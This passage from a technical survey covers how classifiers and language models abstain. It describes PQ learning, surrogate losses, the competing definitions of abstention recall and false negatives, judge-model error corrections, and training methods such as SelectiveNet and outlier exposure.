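In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) study what a learner can guarantee without knowing anything about the source of the test inputs. An adversary who knows the trained model may even choose them. They assume that there are two classes, that the same unknown function f gives the correct answers in training and testing, and that f belongs to a known family of functions, such as all intervals on a line.

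The learner must be able to abstain because, if every training example were identical, it could learn nothing about other inputs. It also has to see the unlabelled test inputs before deciding which to reject. Otherwise, an adversary who found a single error could repeat it thousands of times. Each copy might look normal by itself, so the learner would need to examine the whole batch to detect the problem.

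Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for numbers inside some unknown interval and "no" outside it. The training examples are 10, 20, 30, ..., 100, all labeled "no", so the interval must fit into a single gap between them or lie beyond one end. A test batch has 60 numbers between 40 and 50 and no more than two in any other region. If the learner rejects everything between 40 and 50 and answers "no" elsewhere, it makes at most two errors, wherever the interval is. Without seeing the batch, it would have no basis for choosing which gap to reject, and rejecting all of them would leave almost nothing to answer.

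Goldwasser and colleagues call their goal PQ learning, after the training source P and the test source Q. A learner succeeds if, with high probability, the following sum is below a small target:

(share of new inputs from P that it rejects) + (share of inputs from Q that it answers wrongly)

The second share is a fraction of all test inputs, so it differs from selective risk, which counts only the inputs the model answers. The definition does not directly limit abstentions on Q, because sometimes the learner should reject most test inputs. However, the rejection rate on Q can exceed the rate on P by at most the total variation distance between the two sources. This distance is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they have no inputs in common, in which case the learner may reject every input from Q.

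Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Look for another function in the family that agrees with h on the training inputs but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs that remain.
3. Reject all inputs on which the two disagree, then repeat step 2 until no such function exists.

When the algorithm stops, h makes few errors on the remaining test inputs. The true function f agrees with h on the training inputs, so if h were wrong on many of the remaining test inputs, f would be the kind of function step 2 searches for, and the algorithm would not have stopped.

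The guarantee requires many examples. Let v be the VC dimension of the family, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way (2 for intervals). With n training examples and n test inputs, Rejectron's combined rate of rejections and errors is around √(v/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. Ordinary learning, where training and test inputs come from the same source, achieves about v/n. For v = 10 and n = 100,000, these rates are 1% and 0.01%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the square root in PQ learning.

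Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, avoid this penalty by returning to Chow's costs, with 1 for an error and d for an abstention. Their method considers every function in the family that fits the training labels. It chooses the abstentions that minimise the highest cost that any of these functions, if true, would imply for the test batch. The calculation involves no unknown quantities. Since f is one of the functions considered, the actual cost cannot exceed this worst case. They prove that the expected cost per test input is at most

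d · TV(P, Q) + 2v · log₂(3n)/n

where TV is the total variation distance. If d and TV are both 0.1, v is 10 and n is 100,000, the bound is 0.010 + 0.0036, or about 0.014. The first part is what the learner would pay if it knew which tenth of the inputs was new and abstained on exactly those. The bound limits the average cost over many possible samples, and the cost for a particular sample may be higher.

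In both papers every input has a correct answer, so the guarantees cover unfamiliar inputs but not invalid ones. Suppose the training examples include a "yes" at 3 and another at 7. Every interval that fits them contains 5, so the learner will answer "yes" to a 5, even one from a faulty sensor with nothing in front of it.

The algorithms can also be hard to run. They must repeatedly find the function in the family that best fits a set of labels, which Kalai and Kanade note is computationally intractable even for some simple families. Developers can train a neural network instead, but the guarantee no longer holds. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) describes a different PQ algorithm, from another 2021 paper by Kalai and Kanade, that uses a less demanding search.

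The approach can still work in practice. Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on lower-case handwritten letters and tested it on a mixture of lower-case and capital letters. A simple variant of Rejectron rejected mostly capitals and was highly accurate on the letters it accepted. The researchers warn against using such methods when the training data underrepresent a group of people, because that group would get most of the rejections. In that case it is better to collect more representative data.

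Later researchers have relaxed some of the assumptions. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) extends PQ learning to noisy labels and sets separate targets for errors and rejections. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) presents a PQ learner that trains a classifier in the usual way, then builds the gate from unlabelled training and test inputs. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) adapts Rejectron to sequences of actions, so a system trained to imitate an expert can stop when its environment behaves differently than in training.

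### Learning a gate from examples

Even when training and test inputs come from the same source, developers have to learn Chow's rule from examples. They cannot train directly on the loss that the rule minimizes, because a tiny change to a network's weights usually leaves the number of errors and abstentions the same, so the loss gives no direction for adjusting the weights. Training therefore uses a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if bringing it close to its minimum also brings the original loss close to its minimum.

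Mao (2025) compares two designs in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*. The score-based design adds a class for abstention. The predictor-rejector design uses a separate function r(x) and accepts an input when r(x) is positive.

Mao gives an example that only the predictor-rejector design can solve with linear functions. The inputs are points in a disc, which a straight line divides into two parts. In one part, the labels are random, with both classes equally likely. In the other, a second straight line separates the classes perfectly. If d is below 0.5, the best policy is to abstain on the whole random part, which a linear r can do exactly. In the score-based design, the two classes have scores f₁ and −f₁, and the extra class has score f₂. The model abstains where f₂ is at least as large as both, which gives a wedge-shaped region that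 cannot match the random part. A more complex f₂ would solve the problem, so the example matters less for deep networks, which can represent such functions.

Training the predictor and the rejector together is difficult. Mao proves that a natural family of surrogates is consistent only if the classification loss inside it meets a strict condition, which rules out losses such as the multi-class exponential loss. Three other losses meet it. For one of them, if the model family is flexible enough to include the ideal solution, a surrogate loss within 0.0001 of its minimum guarantees that the loss it replaces is within 0.02 of its own minimum. These three losses settled the open question of whether any consistent surrogate existed for this design with more than two classes, but all of them are awkward to use with neural networks.

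Training in two stages avoids the problem. Developers first train the predictor with any standard loss, or take an existing one, and leave it unchanged. They then train r on the loss

1[the predictor is wrong] · exp(r(x)) + d · exp(−r(x))

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The first term pushes r down on inputs that the predictor gets wrong, and the second pushes r up everywhere. If the predictor is wrong on inputs like x with probability e, the average loss is e · exp(r) + d · exp(−r), which is lowest at r = ½ ln(d/e). This is positive exactly when e is less than d, so the trained rejector reproduces Chow's rule without computing any class probabilities.

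Mao tested both designs on three image collections. The table shows the average cost per test image, with a wrong answer costing 100%.

| Design and training | SVHN, house numbers (d = 3%) | CIFAR-10 (d = 5%) | CIFAR-100 (d = 15%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class, one stage, logistic loss | 1.61% | 4.48% | 10.40% |
| Extra class, one stage, generalised cross-entropy | 2.16% | 3.62% | 14.99% |
| Extra class, two stages | 0.93% | 3.22% | 9.54% |
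| Separate rejector, one stage | 2.22% | 3.64% | 14.99% |
| Separate rejector, two stages | 0.94% | 3.31% | 9.23% |

Two-stage training gave the lowest costs on all three collections, while the choice of design made little difference. The two results of 14.99% are barely better than abstaining on every image, which would give a cost of 15%.

Jiang studied how much the option to abstain helps a learner with a limited number of examples. The analysis covers problems with two classes, error-free labels and a single source. Let d be the cost of abstaining when an error costs 1. If d is 0.5 or more, abstention does not help, in line with Chow's rule. If d is smaller, abstention can reduce the worst-case expected cost by a factor of at most 1/(2d), which is 5 when d is 0.1.

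How much of this reduction a learner gets depends on what it has to learn. If the answer is "yes" above some unknown cut-off, the reduction grows in proportion to 1/d. The learner is uncertain only between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes", so it can abstain there and answer everywhere else. If the answer is "yes" only inside some unknown interval, and there are many examples, the reduction is at most a constant factor, however small d is. Until the learner has seen a "yes", the interval could be in any gap between the examples, so abstaining in a single region would not remove the risk.

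## Abstention recall and false negatives

Researchers disagree about which inputs call for abstention, so they calculate abstention recall in different ways. Some count only inputs labeled as requiring abstention. Others also count every question the model gets wrong, because abstaining would have been better. The same test results can give a recall of 0.75 under the first definition and 0.47 under the second.

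### Five possible outcomes

Suppose every test input has a label for whether the model should answer or abstain. Wen and colleagues sort the model's responses into five groups. The invented counts below are for a test with 800 valid and 200 invalid inputs.

| Label | Model's response | Symbol | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Correct answer | N₁ | 640 |
| Answer | Wrong answer | N₂ | 120 |
| Answer | Abstention | N₃ | 40 |
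| Abstain | Any answer | N₄ | 50 |
| Abstain | Abstention | N₅ | 150 |

The inputs labelled for abstention need only two groups, because any answer to them is an error. These 50 answers are the false negatives, and the 40 abstentions on valid inputs are the over-abstentions. Four measures follow from the counts:

- abstention recall = N₅ / (N₄ + N₅) = 150/200 = 0.75
- abstention precision = N₅ / (N₃ + N₅) = 150/190 = 0.79
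- over-abstention rate = N₃ / (N₁ + N₂ + N₃) = 40/800 = 0.05
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.77

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Unlike an ordinary average, it stays low if either of them is low.

### Two definitions of recall

Kirichenko and colleagues score AbstentionBench with the recall formula above, comparing each response with the question's label. Wen and colleagues print a different formula in their survey:

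N₅ / (N₂ + N₄ + N₅) = 150/320 = 0.47

The extra term, N₂, counts every wrong answer to a valid question as a missed abstention, so recall also depends on how accurately the model answers valid questions. Suppose a new model corrects 100 of the 120 wrong answers but abstains on exactly the same inputs as before. The first recall stays at 0.75, because the model is no better at recognising inputs that call for abstention. The second rises to 150/220, or 0.68, only because the model gives fewer wrong answers.

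There is a good reason to count wrong answers. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, argue that what matters to users is whether the text they receive is correct, so a model should abstain whenever its answer would be wrong. Their main tests use questions that have correct answers. They first make the model answer every question, which shows what it would get wrong, and then apply a method that decides when to abstain. Their recall is

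(abstentions on questions it would get wrong) / (all questions it would get wrong)

The survey's formula only partly matches this. Its denominator includes wrong answers to valid questions, but its numerator leaves out abstentions that prevented such answers. If the model would have wrongly answered 30 of the 40 valid questions it abstained on, Feng and colleagues' formula would count those 30 abstentions in the numerator, giving a recall of 180/350, or 0.51. On a test with only valid questions, N₅ is zero, so the survey's formula gives a recall of zero however well the model avoids errors.

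The survey also counts the same 120 wrong answers as inputs that called for abstention when it computes recall, and as inputs that called for an answer when it computes over-abstention. It then equates one minus recall with the rate of unsafe responses to unsafe prompts. With N₂ in the denominator, a wrong answer to a harmless history question would count as an unsafe response. The formula therefore seems to mix two sensible measures, and it is better to use one or the other.

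The label-based version suits invalid inputs, while the version of Feng and colleagues suits valid questions that a particular model may get wrong. They also use the label-based version on two further sets of questions, one ambiguous and the other about elections held after the models' training, where they expect abstention every time and report how often it happens. Below, abstention recall means the label-based version unless stated otherwise.

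### Recall against a model's own errors

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, trained existing language models to produce an abstention token called IDK, for "I don't know". They tested the models on factual questions that all have answers, and used the original model's errors in place of labels. Their two measures of abstention are:

- IDK recall: of the questions the original model got wrong, the share on which the trained model abstains
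- IDK error rate: of the questions the original model got right, the share on which the trained model abstains

Suppose the original model got 400 of 1,000 questions wrong. If the trained model abstains on 260 of those 400 and on 60 of the 600 that the original got right, its IDK recall is 0.65 and its IDK error rate is 0.10. Developers can use these metrics to compare several ways of training the same original model, because its errors stay fixed, but not to fairly compare models trained from different originals, because the set of "unknown" questions would differ. If the trained model correctly answers a question that the original got wrong, IDK recall counts the correct answer as a missed abstention.

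Cohen and colleagues also report plain "precision", the share of the model's answers that are correct, and "recall", the share of all questions that it answers correctly. Dividing recall by precision gives coverage. On the PopQA question set, a trained model had a recall of 20.5% and a precision of 78.1%, so its coverage was about 26% and it abstained on nearly three questions in four. Someone who mistook the 20.5% for abstention recall would wrongly think that the model rarely abstained.

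A widely reported "hallucination rate" is also closely related to recall against a model's own errors. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original test, which had 6,000 difficult questions, each with one short correct answer. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident. A second model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the firm calculates

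hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

Artificial Analysis' current page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, gives the same formula for the hallucination rate. If no answers are partially correct, one minus this rate is the share of abstentions among all responses that weren't correct. This share equals Feng and colleagues' recall if the model would have answered every question it declined incorrectly. It would probably have got some of them right, so one minus the hallucination rate is an upper limit on their recall. Partially correct answers raise this limit further, because the formula counts them in the model's favour even though they aren't abstentions.

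The hallucination rate is the number of questions a model gets wrong divided by the number it either gets wrong or declines, not by the total number of questions. On the current page, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. It gets 79% right and has a net score of 67, so it gets about 12% wrong. Its hallucination rate is therefore 12/21, or about 57%. A model that got 20% right, got 16% wrong and declined the rest would give more wrong answers but have a hallucination rate of only 16/80, or 20%.

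### Opposite meanings of "false negative"

Researchers who are mainly interested in correct answers often make answering the positive class instead of abstaining, which reverses the terms.

Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, do this. Their test has 2,900 multiple-choice questions, each with five options, one of which is "I Don't Know/None of the Above". For half the questions, they replaced the correct option with a plausible wrong one, so that declining became the right choice. They classify the responses as follows:

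- a correct answer to an answerable question is a true positive
- a wrong answer to an answerable question, or any answer to an unanswerable one, is a false positive
- an abstention on an answerable question is a false negative
- an abstention on an unanswerable question is a true negative

Their false negatives are therefore over-abstentions. They report abstention recall as "unanswerable accuracy". A model that picked at random from the five options would score about 20% on this measure without recognising any unanswerable questions, so zero is the wrong baseline for this kind of test.

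Research on OOD inputs has a similar problem, because many papers treat ordinary inputs as the positive class. The true positive rate is then the share of ordinary inputs that the gate accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of OOD inputs that it accepts. A common measure, FPR95, is the false positive rate at the threshold where the gate accepts 95% of ordinary inputs. It equals one minus abstention recall at an over-abstention rate of 5%. In the worked example, the model answers 760 of the 800 valid inputs (95%) and 50 of the 200 invalid ones. If a gate made these decisions and the invalid inputs were the OOD set, its FPR95 would be 25%.

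Other papers treat OOD inputs as the positive class. FPR95 is then the share of ordinary inputs that the gate rejects when it catches 95% of OOD inputs, which is an over-abstention rate. Lower is better in both cases, so readers can't tell from the number alone which error it measures. The first version is easier to apply because developers can set the threshold using only ordinary inputs. In either version, a correct answer to an unfamiliar but valid input counts as an error.

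The table below applies the competing terms to the worked example.

| Term | Used by | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Kirichenko and colleagues | N₅ / (N₄ + N₅) | 0.75 |
| Recall | Wen and colleagues | N₅ / (N₂ + N₄ + N₅) | 0.47 |
| Recall | Cohen and colleagues | N₁ / all inputs | 0.64 |
| Precision | Kirichenko and colleagues | N₅ / (N₃ + N₅) | 0.79 |
| Precision | Cohen and colleagues, Madhusudhan and colleagues | N₁ / (N₁ + N₂ + N₄) | 0.79 |
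| False negatives | Madhusudhan and colleagues | N₃ | 40 |

The two precisions match only by coincidence, because one is the share of abstentions that were right and the other is the share of right answers among those given.

### Why recall needs a second measure

A model that always abstains has an abstention recall of 1, and some training methods produce such models by accident. Feng and colleagues trained a language model on its own answers, replacing each wrong one with an abstention. On a set of hard reasoning puzzles, the model got so many wrong that most of its training examples were abstentions, and it learned to abstain every time.

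Instructions can have a similar effect. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) tested a model that answers questions about images. An instruction to refuse when the evidence was insufficient raised its abstention recall (its accuracy on unanswerable questions) from 33.2% to 93.8%, but lowered its accuracy on answerable questions from 37.5% to 6.1%.

F1 penalises over-abstention through precision, but precision also depends on the share of test inputs that are invalid. In the next table, the example model's recall stays at 0.75 and its over-abstention rate stays at 5%, while the share of invalid inputs changes.

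| Invalid share of inputs | Model's precision | Model's F1 | F1 of always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 80% | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

When 80% of inputs are invalid, always abstaining gets a higher F1 than a model that makes fairly good decisions. When only 2% are invalid, which may be closer to ordinary use, three out of four of that model's abstentions are mistakes. Kirichenko and colleagues found precision close to 1 on most of their datasets and therefore concentrated on recall. That precision depends on the mix of questions in those datasets and would be lower if fewer questions called for abstention.

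The over-abstention rate avoids this problem because it is calculated only on valid inputs. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) reports it alongside recall and points out that AbstentionBench does not measure it directly. Readers can use the two rates to calculate precision for whatever mix of valid and invalid inputs they expect.

Hasanov and colleagues combine accuracy on answerable and unanswerable inputs into a single score by taking their harmonic mean. In the worked example, the accuracies are 640/800 and 150/200, which gives a harmonic mean of 0.77. A model that always abstains scores zero, whatever the mix of answerable and unanswerable inputs. For the model that answers questions about images, the instruction to refuse lowered the harmonic mean from 35.2% to 11.5%. An ordinary average would have risen from about 35% to 50%, making the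 nearly useless model look better.

The harmonic mean also has a weakness, because accuracy on answerable inputs falls by the same amount whether the model answers wrongly or abstains. If the example had 40 wrong answers and 120 over-abstentions, instead of 120 and 40, the score would still be 0.77, but the over-abstention rate would triple to 15%.

A score can instead penalize wrong answers more than abstentions. Artificial Analysis's net score awards 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering therefore raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, which is Chow's rule with abstentions penalized half as much as errors. A model that always abstained would score 0, and Jackson and colleagues noted that this would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025. They also reported that every model attempted at least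 42% of the questions.

None of these scores shows whether a model noticed what made an input invalid. Paired scoring does this by testing two versions of the same item, one valid and one not, and giving credit only if the model answers the first correctly and abstains on the second. Suppose there are 100 pairs and two models:

- Model A handles 50 pairs perfectly. On each of the other 50, it declines the valid version and answers the invalid one.
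- Model B answers both versions of 50 pairs, getting the valid ones right, and declines both versions of the other 50.

Models A and B both have a recall of 0.5, a precision of 0.5 and an accuracy of 50% on valid inputs. But the paired score is 50% for model A and zero for model B, whose decisions depend only on the topic. A model could behave like B if it had learned to avoid a topic instead of checking whether the question is valid.

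Hasanov and colleagues tested the model on pairs of items with the same image and question, but with the correct option missing from one version. Without any intervention, the model answered 81.1% of the standard versions correctly and abstained on 32.3% of the altered ones, but did both on only 24.6% of pairs. The instruction to refuse raised the paired score to 37.7%, although it severely reduced performance on the other test.

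The valid and invalid versions of an item should differ as little as possible. Itai and colleagues change a single phrase. For example, they ask when the film *Casino Royale* came out, and either include or omit the year that identifies which film is meant. Some of AbstentionBench's maths and science questions also come in pairs, but the invalid version is much shorter because it omits the background, so a model might recognise it by its length.

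### When another model counts the abstentions

Benchmarks with thousands of free-text responses usually rely on another language model, called a judge, to identify the abstentions. AbstentionBench uses a small one, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Kirichenko and colleagues found that its labels matched human judgements 88% of the time.

Judge errors change the measured recall. Let s be the share of real abstentions that the judge recognises, and f the share of real answers that it mistakes for abstentions. If the true recall is r, the measured recall will on average be

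s · r + f · (1 − r)

If the judge mislabels 12% of abstentions and 12% of non-abstentions, a true recall of 0.95 gives a measured recall of about 0.84 (0.88 × 0.95 + 0.12 × 0.05). Most of the apparent false negatives are then the judge's mistakes.

The judge's two error rates are unequal. Kirichenko and colleagues tested three judges and published the accuracy, precision and recall of each, which we can use to calculate approximate values of f. The last two columns show the recall and over-abstention rate that would be measured with each judge for a model whose true values are 0.95 and 5%.

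| Judge | Accuracy | s | f (derived) | Measured recall | Measured over-abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.79 | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.71 | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 6% |

The judges have almost the same accuracy, but the recalls measured with them would differ by up to 8 percentage points. The judge with the most accurate recall also has the least accurate over-abstention rate, because it labels more responses as abstentions overall. Results from benchmarks that use different judges are therefore not directly comparable. With the smallest judge, a model that always abstained would appear to have a recall of only 0.83.

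If s and f are known, one can reverse the calculation:

corrected recall = (measured recall − f) / (s − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator from 1978, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for judges of this kind. For the smallest judge, a measured recall of 0.793 gives (0.793 − 0.09)/(0.83 − 0.09) = 0.95, which is the true recall.

The correction works only if s and f are accurate for the model under test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that the effect of a mismatch grows in proportion to 1/(s − f), so a weak judge can make the corrected figure badly wrong. Here the factor is about 1.35, but it would be 5 for a judge with s = 0.6 and f = 0.4. Even a modest mismatch can push the corrected recall above 1, which is impossible. If the judge recognised 88% of a particular model's abstentions instead of 83%, a true recall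 of 0.95 would be measured as 0.84 and corrected to 1.01.

AbstentionBench's estimates of s and f are uncertain. People labelled 300 responses from two models, and the final test of the judge used half of these. The published scores imply that about 59 of those 150 responses were abstentions. With so few, the true value of s could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.73 to 0.93. It may also differ between models, since some abstain in plainer language than others.

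The judge's instructions also include the label showing whether the question calls for abstention. The instructions warn that this label may be wrong, but it could still bias the judge towards it. The judge would then recognise abstentions more often on invalid questions than on valid ones, and a single value of s would be wrong for both. Itai and colleagues used the same instructions with a larger judge. Hiding the label would remove this risk.

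### How many invalid inputs a test needs

Only inputs that call for abstention count toward recall. The worked example has 200 of them, so its recall of 0.75 has a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The 800 valid inputs do not narrow that margin. Halving it would require four times as many invalid inputs, for a total of 800.

When errors are rare, a test may find none at all, which doesn't prove that the model never makes them. Suppose the true miss rate is m, meaning that the model answers a share m of invalid inputs. The chance of seeing no misses in n independent inputs is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for m gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect result:

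m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a network abstains on all 300 invalid inputs in a test, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its false negative rate is 1.0%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 invalid inputs with no misses. One miss in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and a test with one miss needs about 475 invalid inputs to keep the limit at 1%.

Itai and colleagues report a recall of 1.0 on 128 harmful requests, which puts the upper limit on the miss rate at 2.3%. They ran each request three times, but the 384 runs don't count as independent inputs, because repeating a request measures how much the model's response varies, not how the model responds to requests outside the test.

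The limit also applies only to inputs like those tested. If a gate rejected all 350 invalid images that Yi and colleagues collected, its miss rate on that mixture would probably be below 0.9%. But each of the seven types had only 50 images, so the limit for any one type would be 5.8%. An elbow X-ray looks more like a hand X-ray than a flower does, so a gate could perform much worse on elbows.

Judge errors make rare misses harder to count. If a model correctly abstained on all 300 invalid inputs, AbstentionBench's judge would still be expected to label about 51 of the responses as misses. People can remove these false alarms by rereading only the responses that the judge classifies as answers, but they would still overlook the real misses that it classifies as abstentions, about 9% of all real misses. If they find no misses on 300 inputs, allowing for the overlooked ones raises the upper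 limit on the miss rate from 1.0% to about 1.1%. Rereading about 50 responses is therefore nearly as precise as checking all 300 by hand.

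## Training a classifier to abstain

Developers can set a confidence threshold on a finished classifier, but they can also train the network to abstain. They can train it to learn which ordinary inputs to decline, or show it examples of inputs that call for abstention. Such examples greatly improve abstention on invalid inputs, but they help much less when the new inputs differ from the examples or closely resemble ordinary inputs.

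### A threshold on a finished network

The threshold should come from held-out data, because a network is usually more confident on its training images. In *SelectiveNet*, a threshold that accepted 70% of the CIFAR-10 training images accepted only 60% of the test images.

If the held-out images have labels, developers can also use them to limit the error rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv proposed the following search:

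1. Pick a threshold, then count the held-out images it accepts (n) and the errors among them (k).
2. Find the error rate b at which the chance of seeing k or fewer errors would be only δ:

   Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ

3. If b is below the target, try a lower threshold, which accepts more images. Otherwise try a higher one. Repeat, halving the range each time.

With 5,000 held-out images, the search takes 13 rounds. For 99.9% certainty that all 13 limits hold, δ has to be 0.001/13 in each round.

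The published CIFAR-10 limits look too low for this calculation. For a target of 1%, the chosen threshold accepted 78% of about 5,000 images, with an error rate of 0.79%. Geifman and El-Yaniv report an error limit of 0.99%, but solving the equation with these figures gives about 1.5%. The gate met its target on the separate test images, but with less certainty than 99.9%.

Softmax confidence is a strong baseline. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared it with a method that runs the network many times with random neurons switched off and measures how much the output varies. On ImageNet at 60% coverage, the error rate was about 10% with softmax confidence and over 20% with the other method.

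Even so, the ranking is far from perfect. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares gates with an ideal one that accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one. The CIFAR-10 network was right on about 93.5% of images, so an ideal gate could accept that share without error. The softmax gate still had an error rate of 3.8% at 93% coverage, which means that it accepted more than half of the network's errors. Rabanser and Papernot found that recalibrating the confidence scores rarely helps, because it changes their values but mostly keeps their order.

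The limit on the error rate also applies only to inputs from the same source as the held-out images, so it does not cover a photo of a flower given to a bone-age network.

### Learning which ordinary inputs to decline

*SelectiveNet* trains the predictor and the gate together. The network has a shared body that turns the input into features, followed by three small output sections, called heads:

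- The prediction head f gives the answer.
- The selection head g gives a number between 0 and 1, and the network abstains when this number is below a threshold.
- The auxiliary head h learns the same task as f, but developers discard its answers after training.

For a target coverage c, the training loss is

½ · [R(f, g) + 32 · max(0, c − φ(g))²] + ½ · (average loss of h on all examples)

R and φ are the selective risk and coverage on the training examples. If the target coverage is 80% and the selection head accepts only 70% of examples, the penalty is 32 × 0.1² = 0.32. Coverage above the target carries no penalty.

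Without the auxiliary head, the network would start focusing on a subset of the examples before it had learned useful features, and could settle on the wrong subset. The auxiliary head has to make a prediction for every example, so the shared body keeps learning from all of them.

Geifman and El-Yaniv trained a separate network for each target coverage. They then adjusted each network's threshold on held-out images to match that coverage, which didn't require labels. On CIFAR-10 at 80% coverage, the network misclassified 0.86% of the images it accepted, compared with 1.05% for an ordinary network with a softmax threshold. At 95% coverage, the rates were 4.16% and 4.55%.

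Experiments published in 2023 suggest that such gains come mostly from a better classifier rather than from the selection head. Researchers ignored the trained selectors of SelectiveNet and similar methods and used the networks' classification scores to decide which inputs to reject. This gave better results at every coverage on every dataset they tried.

A method can lower selective risk by improving the classifier's answers without improving the gate that decides when to abstain. Suppose a network gets 200 of 1,000 images wrong, and two methods each decline 200 images, 150 of which the network would have got wrong. The first method leaves the other answers unchanged, so 50 errors remain among 800 answers, for a selective risk of 6.3%. The second also corrects 20 of those errors during training, which lowers the selective risk to 3.8%.

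Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, found the same pattern in language models. They compared models trained to abstain with the original models plus a confidence threshold, at equal coverage. With the best confidence score, the original models would have been wrong on 84.6% of the questions the threshold rejected, compared with 84.3% for the trained models' abstentions. The trained models had a lower error rate because they answered more questions correctly.

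An extra class for abstention can also learn from ordinary inputs alone. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes one such method, Deep Gamblers, which treats classification as a bet. The network divides its stake between the K ordinary classes and a reserve, which is the extra class. Money on the correct class pays out o times the stake, while the reserve comes back unchanged. The loss is the negative logarithm of the total payout:

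−log(o · p_y(x) + pₖ₊₁(x))

Here p_y is the share placed on the correct class and pₖ₊₁ is the share kept in reserve. If no class has a true probability above 1/o, the best strategy is to keep everything in reserve. This matches Chow's rule with d = 1 − 1/o, so a payout of 1.25 corresponds to a penalty of 0.2 for abstaining.

SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers train classifiers to abstain on valid inputs that are hard to classify. Their training data contain no invalid inputs, so the loss never rewards abstaining on them.

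### Adding a class for outliers

Developers can instead give the extra class its own training examples. Papers on this subject call these examples outliers, meaning OOD inputs that the developers have collected for training. The method has four steps:

1. Collect a large and varied set of outliers.
2. Give all of them the label K + 1, where K is the number of ordinary classes.
3. Add one output to the network and train it on both sets with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers.
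4. After training, abstain on any input for which the probability of class K + 1 reaches a chosen threshold.

The loss has the same form for both kinds of example:

(average of −log p_y(x) over ordinary inputs) + (average of −log pₖ₊₁(x) over outliers)

If a flower in the training set gets a probability of 0.1 for class K + 1, its loss is 2.3. Raising the probability to 0.9 reduces the loss to 0.1. The probabilities still have to sum to 1, but the network no longer has to divide that total among wrong answers.

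Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) showed in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* that an ideally trained network's output for class K + 1 would equal the probability that the input is an outlier, which rises with the density ratio. The extra class therefore also estimates the density ratio in the combined rule of Narasimhan and colleagues, but only for outliers like those in the training set.

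### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure uses the same kind of data without adding a class. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, train the network to spread its probability evenly over the ordinary classes when it receives an outlier. The loss for an outlier is

−(log p₁(x) + log p₂(x) + … + log pₖ(x)) / K

With ten classes, the loss on an invalid input is lowest, at 2.30, when the network gives every class a probability of 0.1. If it gives one class 0.91 and the others 0.01 each, the loss is 4.15. The developers multiply this loss by a weight, which was 0.5 in the image experiments, and add it to the usual loss on ordinary inputs. After training, the network abstains when its softmax confidence is low.

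Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks in the usual way, then continued training with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small photographs from the web. They tested this method, called outlier exposure, on outliers from other sources. To catch 95% of these, a CIFAR-10 network had to decline 34.9% of ordinary images before outlier exposure and 9.5% afterwards. For a CIFAR-100 network, the share fell from 62.7% to 38.5%.

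Outlier exposure doesn't keep ambiguity separate from unfamiliarity. According to Bitterwolf and colleagues, the confidence of an ideally trained network would be

p_in(x) · max p(x) + (1 − p_in(x))/K

where p_in(x) is the probability that the input is ordinary and max p(x) is the highest class probability if it is. Suppose an image is certainly ordinary but equally likely to show a cat or a dog. With ten classes, its confidence is 0.5. Another image has only a 44% chance of being ordinary, in which case it certainly shows a cat. Its confidence is 0.44 + 0.56/10, which is also 0.5. An extra class would distinguish the two, with probabilities of 0 and 56% for "outlier".

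### Comparing the two methods

In *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021), Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues tested the extra class on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used 100,000 images from the Tiny Images dataset as training outliers and took the test outliers from other sources. The table shows the percentage of ordinary images that each network had to decline to catch 95% of the test outliers.

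| Test outliers | CIFAR-10, outlier exposure | CIFAR-10, extra class | CIFAR-100, outlier exposure | CIFAR-100, extra class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
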